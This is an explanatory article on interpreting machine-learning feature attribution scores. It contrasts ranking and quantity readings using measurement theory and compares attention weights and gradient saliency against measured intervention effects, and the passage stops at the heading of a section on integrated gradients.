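# Should feature attributions be read as rankings or as quantities?

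## What an attribution score says, and how to test it

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by assigning a number, the attribution score, to each item that may have contributed to it. The items can be the model's inputs, such as the words of a sentence or the fields of a form, or parts of its interior, such as a layer, a connection between two units or a direction in its activation space. Engineers use the scores to find bugs, auditors to check whether a model relies on something it should ignore, and researchers to choose which parts of a network to study more closely. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend such methods for triage, debugging and a first audit, but consider them insufficient on their own for finding out how the model computes its answer.

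Suppose a bank's model rates loan applicants from 0 to 100 using income, existing debt and years at the current address. One applicant receives a 70, and an attribution method returns 4 for income, 2 for debt and 1.9 for address. A loan officer might conclude that income mattered most, that it mattered twice as much as debt, and that debt and address mattered about equally. The first conclusion is a ranking reading because it uses only the order of the scores. The other two depend on the size of the scores, so they are quantity readings. The loan officer can't tell from the scores alone whether the quantity readings are justified.

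Five kinds of score are in wide use. An attention weight is the share of weight that a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, gives one token (a word or a piece of one) in the weighted average it computes at another token. Gradient saliency is the rate at which the output changes as an input changes. A SHAP value, an idea from game theory, is a feature's average contribution to one prediction, in units of the output, over all the orders in which the features could be added. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if one replaced an internal activation with its value from another input (activation patching makes the replacement and measures the change). A probe coefficient is a weight in a simple classifier or regression, usually linear, that a researcher fits to a model's activations to predict some property, such as a word's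 part of speech, and its size depends on the units of the activations it multiplies. Because these scores measure different things, "twice as large" probably doesn't mean the same thing in all of them.

### Five readings and their scales

The table below orders the readings from weakest to strongest. The last column lists changes to the scores that would keep a true reading true.

| Reading | What the loan officer would say | Rescalings that leave it unchanged |
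|---|---|---|
| In the top k | "Income and debt are the two that matter most" | Any increasing function, and any reshuffling inside the top k or below it |
| Ordered | "Income matters more than debt, and debt more than address" | Any increasing function |
| Signed | "In that order, and all three raised the rating" | Any increasing function that keeps zero at zero |
| Ratio | "Income matters twice as much as debt" | Multiplication by a positive constant |
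| Amount | "Income moved the rating by 4 points" | None, once the unit of output is fixed |

This way of sorting claims comes from measurement theory, which owes much to a dispute over whether sensations can be measured. A committee of the British Association had debated the question for seven years without agreement when Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed asking instead which transformations of a scale's numbers preserve the information they carry. The scale of mineral hardness is ordinal, so any numbers that increase with hardness will work. Length has a ratio scale, so the only allowed change is to multiply every value by a constant, as in converting inches to feet. Fahrenheit and Celsius are interval scales, which fall between the two, because their zero is a convention and only differences can be compared.

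Building on this idea, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) proposed in *Basic Measurement Theory* that a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible change of scale. If today's maximum is 110 °F and yesterday's was 100 °F, the ratio is 1.10. In Celsius the ratio is 1.15, so whether today is "ten per cent hotter" depends on the scale.

The same is true of the loan scores. Squaring them gives 16, 4 and 3.61, which keeps their order but makes income seem to matter four times as much as debt instead of twice. Subtracting 3 from each score also keeps the order, but changes debt's score from 2 in the applicant's favour to 1 against her. Claims about shares of the total, such as "income accounts for half", need a ratio scale, just as "twice as much" does.

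SHAP values and attention weights come from definite formulas, and an attention weight of 0.4 is twice an attention weight of 0.2. That makes attention weights a ratio scale of attention. They are also a ratio scale of influence on the output only if influence equals the score times a constant that is the same for every item. If influence is merely some increasing function of the score, the scores are an ordinal scale of influence, however exact their formula. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022), a paper on how to grade search engines, similarly notes that numbers attached to ranks acquire meaning when some outside fact fixes them, as a university's pay scale fixes a salary for each rank of professor. For attribution, the outside fact has to come from an experiment on the model.

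### The intervention effect

The experiment consists in changing an item and seeing what the output does. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly simplified, the intervention effect of an item S on an input x is

effect(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced)),

where f is the model and M is whatever number the experimenter reads off its output. Give the loan applicant the average applicant's income, leave everything else alone, and suppose the rating drops from 70 to 60. The intervention effect of income is then 10 points. The average income serves here as the baseline, the value that stands for the feature's absence, and overwriting a feature with a neutral value of this kind is an ablation.

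The definition leaves three choices open, and each of them can alter the answer.

One is the replacement value, or baseline. Replacing the applicant's income with zero would presumably hurt the application more than replacing it with an average income. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of the formulas that researchers use to grade explanations, warn that the baseline significantly affects the result of any test built on it. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, tested this on flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's motion vision with 604 classes of connection, few enough to remove each in turn. Dhawan replaced the current through a connection with nothing, with its own average on the same film, with its average over other films, or with the current from a different stimulus. The average from the same film leaked information about the stimulus, so the average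 over other films became the main test. Attribution patching scores computed for that main test had a rank correlation of 0.872 with its measured effects. Scores computed for replacement with nothing had a rank correlation of only 0.126 with the same measured effects. This mismatch ruined the full order but left the top-k reading largely intact. The AUROC, which measures how reliably the scores separate the important connections from the rest (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), fell only from 0.970 to 0.933.

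Attribution scores also depend on which output is measured. Many classifiers compute log-odds, the logarithm of the odds in favour of an answer, and convert them to a probability at the end. Suppose the log-odds are 4, and replacing one feature lowers them to 1 while replacing another lowers them to 2.5. In log-odds the effects are 3 and 1.5, a ratio of two. In probability they are about 25 and 6 percentage points, a ratio of more than four. The order must be the same on both scales for single replacements on a single input, because both effects start from the same original output and the conversion is an increasing function. When effects are averaged over many inputs, the order can change. And if the bank approves everyone who scores above 50 and only the decision is measured, a replacement that lowers an applicant's score from 70 to 60 has an effect of zero.

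The last choice is whether to change items one at a time or together. *Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy model whose output is the larger of two inputs, both equal to 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so each has an intervention effect of zero, but setting both to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Either input is sufficient for the output, but neither is necessary. An experimenter can also keep the supposedly important items and replace all the others. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which trains its scores directly against interventions, tried both replacing the top k items and replacing everything else. Each kind of training gave the better results on tests that used the same kind of replacement.

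"Causal importance" therefore has a separate value for each combination of replacement, output and grouping, and more values still if one separates a component's direct contribution from what reaches the output through later components. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) found published applied papers claiming that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by as many units as its score. None of these values justifies that claim. For example, a score of 4 that compares the applicant's income with a baseline income does not measure the effect of one more dollar.

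### Tests of order and tests of size

We can compare the scores with the measured effects to see how well they agree. Suppose the three loan features, each replaced alone, have effects of 10, 9 and 1 points.

| Feature | Score | Intervention effect (points) | Points of effect per unit of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (A) | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Debt (B) | 2 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Address (C) | 1.9 | 1 | 0.5 |

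Several tests use only the order of the scores. Spearman's rho is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's rank by score and its rank by effect (the formula assumes no ties). Kendall's tau is the number of item pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Both range from −1 to 1. Stevens noted that rank-order correlation, strictly speaking, assumes equal steps between successive ranks, which an ordinal scale doesn't provide. Kendall's tau avoids this assumption because it uses only whether one item ranks above or below another. Top-k overlap counts the items that appear in both top-k lists. Deletion in ranked order removes items cumulatively, starting with the highest-scoring, and records how quickly the output falls. It doesn't require a separate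 measurement for every item, but it mixes individual effects with joint ones.

Tests of size use the values themselves. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores and effects follow a straight line. A regression of effects on scores also gives the slope and intercept of that line. The relative error is the gap between score and effect as a fraction of the effect, so it is useless when the effect is close to zero. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap, in units of the output.

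On the loan example, the scores rank the features perfectly. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau are both 1, and the top-1 and top-2 lists match. But the Pearson correlation is about 0.62, and if the scores are read as rating points, they are off by 4.6 points on average, with relative errors of 60, 78 and 90 per cent. Converting the scores to points with the best-fitting straight line, which has a slope of about 2.6, doesn't fix this. It predicts effects of 10.2 for income, 5.0 for debt and 4.8 for address, which puts debt four points too low and address nearly four too high. Someone comparing the raw scores would also conclude that debt matters half as much as income and about as much as address, when it actually has nine-tenths of income's effect and nine times address's. The gaps between scores are misleading too, since income's lead over debt is twenty times debt's lead over address in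 the scores but only one-eighth of it in the effects.

A higher Pearson correlation would not have justified reading the scores as ratios. Adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged, so it can equal 1 even when the effect is three times the score plus 5. Scores of 4 and 2 would then go with effects of 17 and 11, and the first effect would not be twice the second. A ratio reading needs a regression line that passes through zero with little scatter, or small relative errors after all scores are multiplied by the same constant. Reading scores as amounts also requires a slope of 1, so the natural test is the mean absolute error in the original units. The signed reading can be tested by counting the items whose score and effect have the same sign. Real measurements can't be expected to be exactly proportional, and Suppes and Zinnes suggested that for approximate scales it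 is sensible to claim proportionality within a stated margin.

Researchers do not always match the test to the claim. In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) make a claim about ratios, that the size of a score should be proportional to the prediction error expected if the feature's value were unknown. But they test it with Spearman's correlation, which compares only rank order, so the loan scores would pass perfectly. (A second check counts the features wrongly given a zero or non-zero score.) Barez and colleagues allow either Pearson or Spearman as a measure of "effect agreement" and reserve the mean absolute error for scores meant to estimate effects. They calculate the correlation across inputs, for one component at a time, so a high value means that a component's score rises with its effect but doesn't show whether that component matters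 more than another. The measures that Subhash and colleagues collect for comparing two explanations first normalise each set of scores to sum to one, which preserves the ratios between scores but not their amounts.

*RankingSHAP* (2024), a method for explaining search results, evaluates the order and size of attributions separately. It grades order by summing the differences in rank and size by summing the absolute differences in value, with a top-k version of each. Wang and colleagues also test the two separately. To test size, they remove items from the top of the ranking until those items account for, say, 30 per cent of the total score, then start again and remove items from the bottom until they account for the same share. If the scores are proportional to influence, the output should fall equally far both times. They ran this test and the corresponding tests of order on the VGG16 image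 classifier, using 9,600 photographs. No method did best on every criterion. GradCAM, which draws coarse heat maps, did relatively well at putting sufficient pixels first but poorly at giving them proportionate scores.

A test of size can also make the scores look better than they are. On the 64 components of one reward model (a model that grades another model's answers), *reward-lens* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.42 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.125, because a single extreme component can dominate a Pearson correlation.

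### When the order is wrong

A small change in attribution scores can also make the ranking wrong. In the loan example, the method placed debt above address by only a tenth of a unit. If it had returned 2.1 for address instead of 1.9, address would have moved ahead of debt. Spearman's rho would have dropped from 1 to 0.5 and Kendall's tau to 0.33, and the top two would have included a feature worth one point instead of a feature worth nine. The Pearson correlation would have dropped only from 0.62 to 0.55.

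If each score can be wrong by up to e in either direction, the order of two items is secure only when their scores differ by more than 2e. Income is therefore sure to rank above debt if e is below 1, but debt is sure to rank above address only if e is below 0.05. Long lists usually end with many scores near zero, where the gaps are smallest, and the measured effects are also noisy. Dhawan ran every intervention three times and found the same top 20 and top 40 connections in each pair of runs, with rank correlations of at least 0.98 over the full list. Dhawan still declined to interpret the order of the near-zero effects.

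Errors much larger than the gaps between items still preserve the order if they amount to applying the same increasing function to every item. A method that reported the logarithm of each effect would turn 100, 10 and 1 into 2, 1 and 0, which changes the ratios but keeps the order. The order can change when the distortion differs between items, as it may when features have different units or carry overlapping information. In the loan example, one unit of score corresponds to 4.5 points of effect for debt and about half a point for address, so the order is correct more by luck than because of the method.

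Tests of order also have limits. Spearman's rho penalises a swap of income and debt, whose effects differ by one point, as much as a swap of debt and address, whose effects differ by eight. Deleting inputs in ranked order can miss a mistake altogether. Wang and colleagues add a third input, which does nothing, to their model that outputs the larger of two inputs. One set of scores ranks the useless input first, and another ranks it second, between the two that matter. In both cases the output stays the same until the last deletion, so the test gives the two rankings the same grade.

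## Attention weights compared with the effect of removing them

Of the five kinds of score, only the attention weight is used by the model itself. Researchers calculate the other four afterwards. Obtaining an attention weight therefore takes almost no extra computation. Whether the weights show which words produced the answer depends on what the rest of the model does with them, even though a sentence shaded by attention looks like a record of those words.

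### Weights and the vectors they multiply

A transformer layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. For every token, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token i in a language model, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each token j up to and including i. The result is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Dividing it by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, gives a raw score s_ij. The softmax function then turns the raw scores into weights:

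α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_n exp(s_in).

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head's output at position i is the weighted average of the value vectors, o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j.

How much a token adds to the output depends on both its attention weight and the length of the value vector that the weight multiplies. Suppose three tokens have raw scores of 3, 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The first token's weight is about seven times the second's. If the first value vector has a length of 0.1 and the other two have a length of 1, the products have lengths of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.04, so the first token adds less to the output than the second despite its larger weight.

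Something similar happens at the start of a text, where language models put a large weight on the first token almost regardless of what it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the sink keeps the model from mixing information from different tokens too thoroughly as it passes through the layers. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's key and value vectors are both unusually short, and the key attracts weight because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compares value vectors in five open-weight models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. The first token's vector had a median length 0.05 to 0.30 times that of a typical vector in the same head.

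Models that take images also have attention sinks. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) examined ten vision-language models on questions about objects in photographs. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object and received at least 100 times an equal share of the attention. In four of the models, the sinks held 29 to 77 per cent of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the size of the attention output. The most-attended image token almost never lay on the object. They then edited the sinks' keys so that the sinks stopped attracting attention. Accuracy changed by at most three points, and the most-attended token now lay on the object in 16 to 72 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

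The image sinks in the Gemma-4 models also held most of the attention within the image, but they had value vectors of ordinary length and dominated the output of their layers. A token with 70 per cent of the attention can therefore contribute almost nothing in one family of models and a great deal in another.

### Value-weighted attention

A natural fix is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed this method, now usually called value-weighted attention, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They tested it on BERT, an early transformer language model, using 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT gives large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, although earlier work had found that changing those weights did not affect its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vector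 tended to be short where its weight was large (Spearman correlation −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out when multiplied.

For ordinary words, the same correlation was only −0.06, so the vector lengths don't systematically cancel the weights. But rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weight had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06). BERT thus discounts common words in a way that a map of its attention weights would not show.

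Kobayashi and colleagues also used a German-to-English translation model to see which German word each English word attended to most. Ranking by value-weighted attention instead of raw attention lowered the error rate from 29.8 to 25.0 per cent in the best layer. They measured error against human word alignments, not by intervening on the model, and tested only the top-ranked German word for each English word.

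Vector lengths still leave out direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, so both would get high scores while together adding nothing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore add a third factor:

c_ij = α_ij × (‖v_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, v_j).

Here v_j is the value vector after the head's final linear map. The cosine is 1 when v_j points the same way as the output, 0 when it is at right angles and −1 when it points the opposite way. The scores add up to 1, like attention weights, but a token whose v_j points against the output gets a negative score.

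Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared the scores on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text, then did the same with the lowest-ranked tokens. If the ranking is good, predictions should get much worse in the first test and only slightly worse in the second. Raw attention did worst, value-weighted attention did better, and contribution weights did best at every removal rate. This is good evidence that the repairs improve the order of the scores, but it doesn't show whether their sizes are accurate, because both tests use only the order.

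The comparison also left out the sinks, because deleting them disrupts a language model and Cunningham and Muça Cirone wanted to measure the influence of meaningful words. They argue that a sink's value vector points against the vectors of the other tokens and so reduces a head's output when no other token is relevant to the head. If so, a sink can strongly affect the output without carrying information about the text. Zhang and colleagues' edit was probably harmless because the freed attention went to the text's own sink, which could reduce the output in the same way.

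Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined value-weighted attention with measured effects in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, a study of how a model continues a sequence of numbers whose steps repeat. They multiplied each head's value-weighted attention by the change in the answer's probability when they patched that head's output. Among 59 tokens, the one whose position stored the step the model needed had the third-highest score. When they replaced the model's internal states one position at a time, that same position produced a sharp effect. Because the score included the measured effect of patching every head, it did not identify the token from attention alone.

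### Erasing weights in text classifiers

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) was an early comparison of attention weights with the measured effects of removing them. Serrano and Smith trained some classifiers to sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and others to predict the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some models applied attention to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences, while others applied it once to all the words. The models also differed in their encoder, which mixes each word with its context before the attention layer. Some had a recurrent encoder that covered the whole text, some had a convolutional encoder that covered only a few neighbouring words, and some had none.

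Serrano and Smith measured an item's effect by setting its weight in the final attention layer to zero, rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1, and running the rest of the classifier. Without the rescaling, the representation of the text would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. They recorded whether the predicted class changed and how far the output probabilities moved, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

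They first compared the effect of removing the item with the highest weight with the effect of removing a random item. Removing the top item had the larger effect in the vast majority of cases, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were close. This supports reading the weights as a ranking. But even when the top weight was larger by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero. The difference rose clearly only at still larger gaps in weight, when a single item had nearly all of it.

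Removing the top item also left most decisions unchanged. In the models with sentence-level attention and a recurrent encoder, the predicted class changed for about 9 per cent of the Yahoo questions, 14 per cent of the IMDB reviews and 10 per cent of the Amazon and Yelp reviews. The low figures surprised Serrano and Smith because these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. Removing the top item still changed decisions more often than removing a random one. In 8.7 per cent of Yahoo cases, removing the top item changed the decision but removing the random item did not, and the reverse happened in 1.3 per cent.

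A little algebra explains how a large weight can have a small effect. If r is the weighted average of all the other items after rescaling, removing item j changes the attention output by

α_j (r − v_j).

The effect of removing an item depends on both its attention weight and how much it differs from the rest. If a question about football mentions the sport in four sentences, the value vector of each may be close to the average of the other three, so removing any one of them changes little. Removing a sentence with a weight of 0.5 can then have nearly the same effect as removing one with a weight of 0.1. Serrano and Smith suggest the same kind of redundancy as a partial explanation for their results.

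Removing several items avoids this problem. Serrano and Smith removed items from the top of the ranking downwards until the decision changed, and counted the removals. They compared the attention order with a random order, an order based on gradients (how fast the probability of the predicted class changes with each weight), and an order based on the gradient multiplied by the weight. The attention order often needed fewer removals than the random order. But in 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

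Some decisions changed only after a large share of the text had been removed, which makes the list of removed words useless as an explanation. This seems to be largely due to the encoder. In the models without an encoder, far fewer removals were enough to change a decision, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. A recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a word over many positions, so the weight at a position applies to a mixture of words rather than to the word that a heat map would shade.

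### Other weights that give the same answer

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the attention weight on a word agrees with the effect of removing the word from the input. They used ten datasets, including film reviews, hospital records and questions about news articles. In their recurrent models, the mean Kendall correlation between weights and removal effects ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the dataset and the class. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.44 means that the weights rank 72 per cent of word pairs in the same order as the removal effects do. At 0.05 the figure is about 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

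The correlations between attention and gradients were similar, from 0.08 to 0.47. They were higher, from 0.48 to 0.84, in models with a simple encoder that processed each word separately. This fits Serrano and Smith's finding that attention is a better guide when the encoder hasn't combined information from different words.

Jain and Wallace point out that long texts contain many irrelevant words, whose arbitrary order pulls their measure, Kendall's tau, towards zero even if the few important words are ranked correctly. Attention might therefore rank the top words better than the correlations suggest. But removal effects agreed more with gradients than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Noise alone is unlikely to explain this difference, because it should also weaken the agreement with gradients.

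In their other experiment, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights instead of the words. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and searched for the set of weights that differed most from the original while moving the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste". A very different set emphasised "was" and gave the same prediction, and random shuffles moved the output by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace concluded that highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction would be misleading. There were exceptions. When the model predicted diabetes from a hospital record, the prediction usually depended on a few words, and moving attention away from those words changed the output considerably.

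Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but criticized the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without asking whether any trained model would produce them. An average film review in the data has 179 words, and the model reduces them to a single number, so unsurprisingly many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the original one false.

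Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In one, they replaced the learned weights with equal weights. This hardly changed performance on two news datasets, so they dropped those datasets, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". In another, they trained the same model from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies from this alone. On the diabetes data, it varied a good deal for patients without the diagnosis, so some of Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights were less remarkable than they had seemed.

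In the test most favourable to attention, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights from a trained recurrent model and imposed them on a simpler model that processed each word without its context. On the diabetes data, the simpler model reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on the positive class, with a maximum of 1) of 0.753 with these weights and 0.404 with equal weights. On the film reviews, the scores were 0.905 and 0.863. The learned weights contain information about which words are useful, and that information isn't specific to the model that produced them.

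In their last test, they trained whole models to give the same predictions as the original but with attention as different as possible from the original's. The resulting weights were poor guides for the simpler model on three of four datasets. Still, the test showed that models with similar predictions and very different attention exist. On the film reviews, one had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and its attention differed from the original's by an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69.

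The reply rebuts the charge that attention weights are arbitrary. It gives less support to reading them as rankings of effects, because the low Kendall correlations still stand. It gives no support to reading them as quantities, since none of the four tests measures whether a word with twice the weight has twice the effect. For both readings, the dispute over alternative weights is partly a distraction, because whether a set of weights is the only one that gives a particular answer doesn't determine whether it ranks the words correctly.

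### Large weights with small effects in newer models

Block Attention Residuals, a recent architecture, allow an unusually direct comparison of weight and effect. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. Block Attention Residuals replace this total with a weighted average of the outputs of earlier layers, grouped into blocks, with weights set by a learned softmax. These routing weights apply to layers rather than tokens, but like attention weights, they are positive, add up to 1 and multiply vectors.

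Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested a model of this kind with 0.6 billion parameters on 200 questions that required looking up a value in a short list. Javadov removed one group of sources at a time and rescaled the other weights, as Serrano and Smith had done. The table below shows the average drop in the log-probability of the correct answer after each removal. One pair of columns covers the attention part of each layer, and the other covers the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

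| Source removed | Weight, attention part | Cost | Weight, feed-forward part | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings (the model's initial input) | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Last completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the feed-forward part, the current block had a weight of 0.603, and removing it raised the loss by 1.25. The embeddings had less than half that weight, but removing them raised the loss by 6.38, about five times as much. With natural logarithms, an increase of 1.25 divides the probability of the correct answer by about 3.5, and an increase of 6.38 divides it by about 590. The last completed block had a weight of about 0.09 in both parts, and removing it caused almost no increase in loss. The embeddings had similar weights in the two parts, 0.195 and 0.228,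 but the increases in loss from removing them differed by a factor of nearly 50.

The weights match the removal effects much better in order than in size. In each part, the two sources with the largest weights are also the two whose removal reduces performance the most, although the weights rank those two in reverse. Spearman's rho is 0.8 in both parts. This is weak evidence because it comes from only four sources and a single trained model. The weights are also averaged over only the questions that the model answered correctly, while the removal effects are measured on all 200.

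Javadov's control shows that removal can have different effects even when the weights are identical. The control was an ordinary model, loaded through the same code, with a fixed formula that gave the current block an average weight of 0.84 in both the attention and feed-forward parts, whatever the input. Removing that block worsened performance by 2.64 in the attention part and 8.82 in the feed-forward part.

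Attention over tokens in a small mathematical transformer also gives a roughly correct order with misleading details. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained a two-layer model to classify elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation, as rank 0 or rank 1. The rank measures how large a curve's set of rational solutions is. The model took a sequence of 128 numbers called Frobenius traces as input and was right about 99 per cent of the time. The traces at prime positions determine the rest, so a good method can concentrate on the primes. The Mestre-Nagao heuristic, a known formula for estimating the rank, does this with a weighted sum over primes. The weights in one of the model's most important neurons nearly matched the formula's, with a Spearman correlation of 0.997.

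Prime positions also received more attention on average than composite ones in 198 of the 200 first-layer heads across 50 trained models. Konda then measured each position's effect in one representative model by activation patching, replacing the state at that position with one from a curve of the other class. Seven of the ten positions with the largest effects were prime, although primes make up less than a quarter of the 128 positions.

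Within the primes, however, attention weight was a poor guide to effect. Position 31 had the largest effect, shifting the output by 3.4 per cent of the difference between the two curves, but received an attention weight below 0.01. Position 11 received 0.101, the highest weight in Konda's comparison, but was not among the ten positions with the largest effects. Position 13 was high on both lists. The comparison uses the weights of a single head, so other heads may have given position 31 more weight. Even so, it shows that ranking tokens by their weights in one head can be misleading.

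### Moving attention on purpose

If the size of an attention weight measured influence, increasing the weight should change the output. Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested this in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* by adding a constant to the raw attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They had reason to expect an improvement, because inserting commas at clause boundaries had helped some of the models predict later words.

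At the strongest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 per cent. GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got slightly worse at long ones, so its net change was about zero. The larger LLaMA model got worse, but that result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through what the model computes at their positions rather than through how much attention they receive.

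Their test is weaker than it appears from the percentages. In OPT, the average weight rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and a change that small might have little effect even if weights were proportional to influence. They also confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions back, while many of the null results are for tokens 40 to 90 positions back. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies, because the models were never trained with the altered weights.

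Zhang and colleagues made a much larger change. They forced the sinks' attention onto the image instead of letting it return to the text, which raised the attention on the object in question by up to 2.6 times. Accuracy stayed the same, although a heat map would have suggested that the model was now relying far more on the right part of the picture.

With the attention sinks removed, the highest weights were still useful for choosing where to look. When a model became uncertain partway through its reasoning, Zhang and colleagues cropped the region with the most remaining attention and gave it to the model as a second image. This improved accuracy in 39 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, with a mean gain of 4.3 points, although part of the gain may come from having a second image at all. An auditor can similarly use attention to choose which tokens to remove first. The weights are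 much less useful for judging how much more important one token is than another, because they leave out the length and direction of the value vectors and whether other tokens carry the same information.

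## Gradient saliency and integrated gradients when the model saturates

Gradients exist for almost any neural network, not just those with attention weights, and the software that trains the network already computes them. The saliency score of input i is the partial derivative ∂f/∂x_i, with all other inputs held fixed. For an image classifier, *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the difference a tiny change in a pixel would make to the score for a class.

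A gradient is a rate, with units of output per unit of input. If the loan rating has a derivative of 0.2 points per thousand dollars of income, recording income in dollars would shrink the score to 0.0002 and might move income from the top of the ranking to the bottom, although the model would treat every applicant as before. To estimate an intervention effect, one has to multiply the derivative by the difference between the input and its baseline. With average income as the baseline, an applicant who earns 20,000 dollars more than average would get 0.2 × 20 = 4 points for income. This estimate is exact for a linear model, because the rate is the same everywhere, but in a neural network the rate at the applicant's own income may differ greatly from the rate at lower incomes.

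### When the output levels off

Suppose a model's output is f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x), which rises steeply at first and then flattens, or saturates. At x = 1 the gradient is 5 exp(−5), or about 0.034. But replacing x with a baseline of 0 lowers the output from 0.993 to 0, so the gradient underestimates the effect by a factor of about 30.

Saturation can also reverse the order of the scores. An example is f(x, y) = 1 − exp(−5x) + 0.2y at x = y = 1, where y is an added second feature with a modest linear effect.

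| | Feature x | Feature y |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.034 | 0.2 |
| Effect of replacing the feature with 0 | 0.993 | 0.2 |
| Effect of replacing the feature with 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

The gradient scores y about six times as high as x, but removing x has about five times the effect of removing y. The order changes because saturation shrinks one score but not the other. The last row shows that the gradient ranks the features correctly for a small change, so the mistake is reading it as the effect of a large one.

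Image classifiers saturate in practice. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) studied Inception, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Inception labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with high gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out parts of those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966. Even an auditor who used the gradients only to find the top-k pixels would have looked at the wrong part of the picture.

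One experiment tested how common saturation was by multiplying the brightness of every pixel in 30 random photographs by a factor α that rose from 0 to 1. The output flattened in all 30 cases, in most of them by about α = 0.2, when the picture was still very dark. The gradient at full brightness therefore described a region where the output barely changed.

Some of this saturation comes from the softmax function, which turns a classifier's raw class scores (logits) into probabilities. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* that softmax multiplies the gradient of a class's logit by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the class. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. It is the same for every pixel in an image, so by itself it doesn't change their order, but it makes the scores for a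 confident prediction smaller than those for a doubtful one. Softmax can't be the whole explanation, because Sundararajan and colleagues found that the logits and the activations in the network's intermediate layers flattened too.

Gradients are also noisy. Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see, and the gradient for a single pixel fluctuated strongly, even as a fraction of the largest gradient in the image. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting gradients. Fifty noisy copies were usually enough to produce maps that looked cleaner. The average still measures how the output responds to small changes, so it reduces the noise without removing the effect of saturation.

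### Adding up gradients along a path

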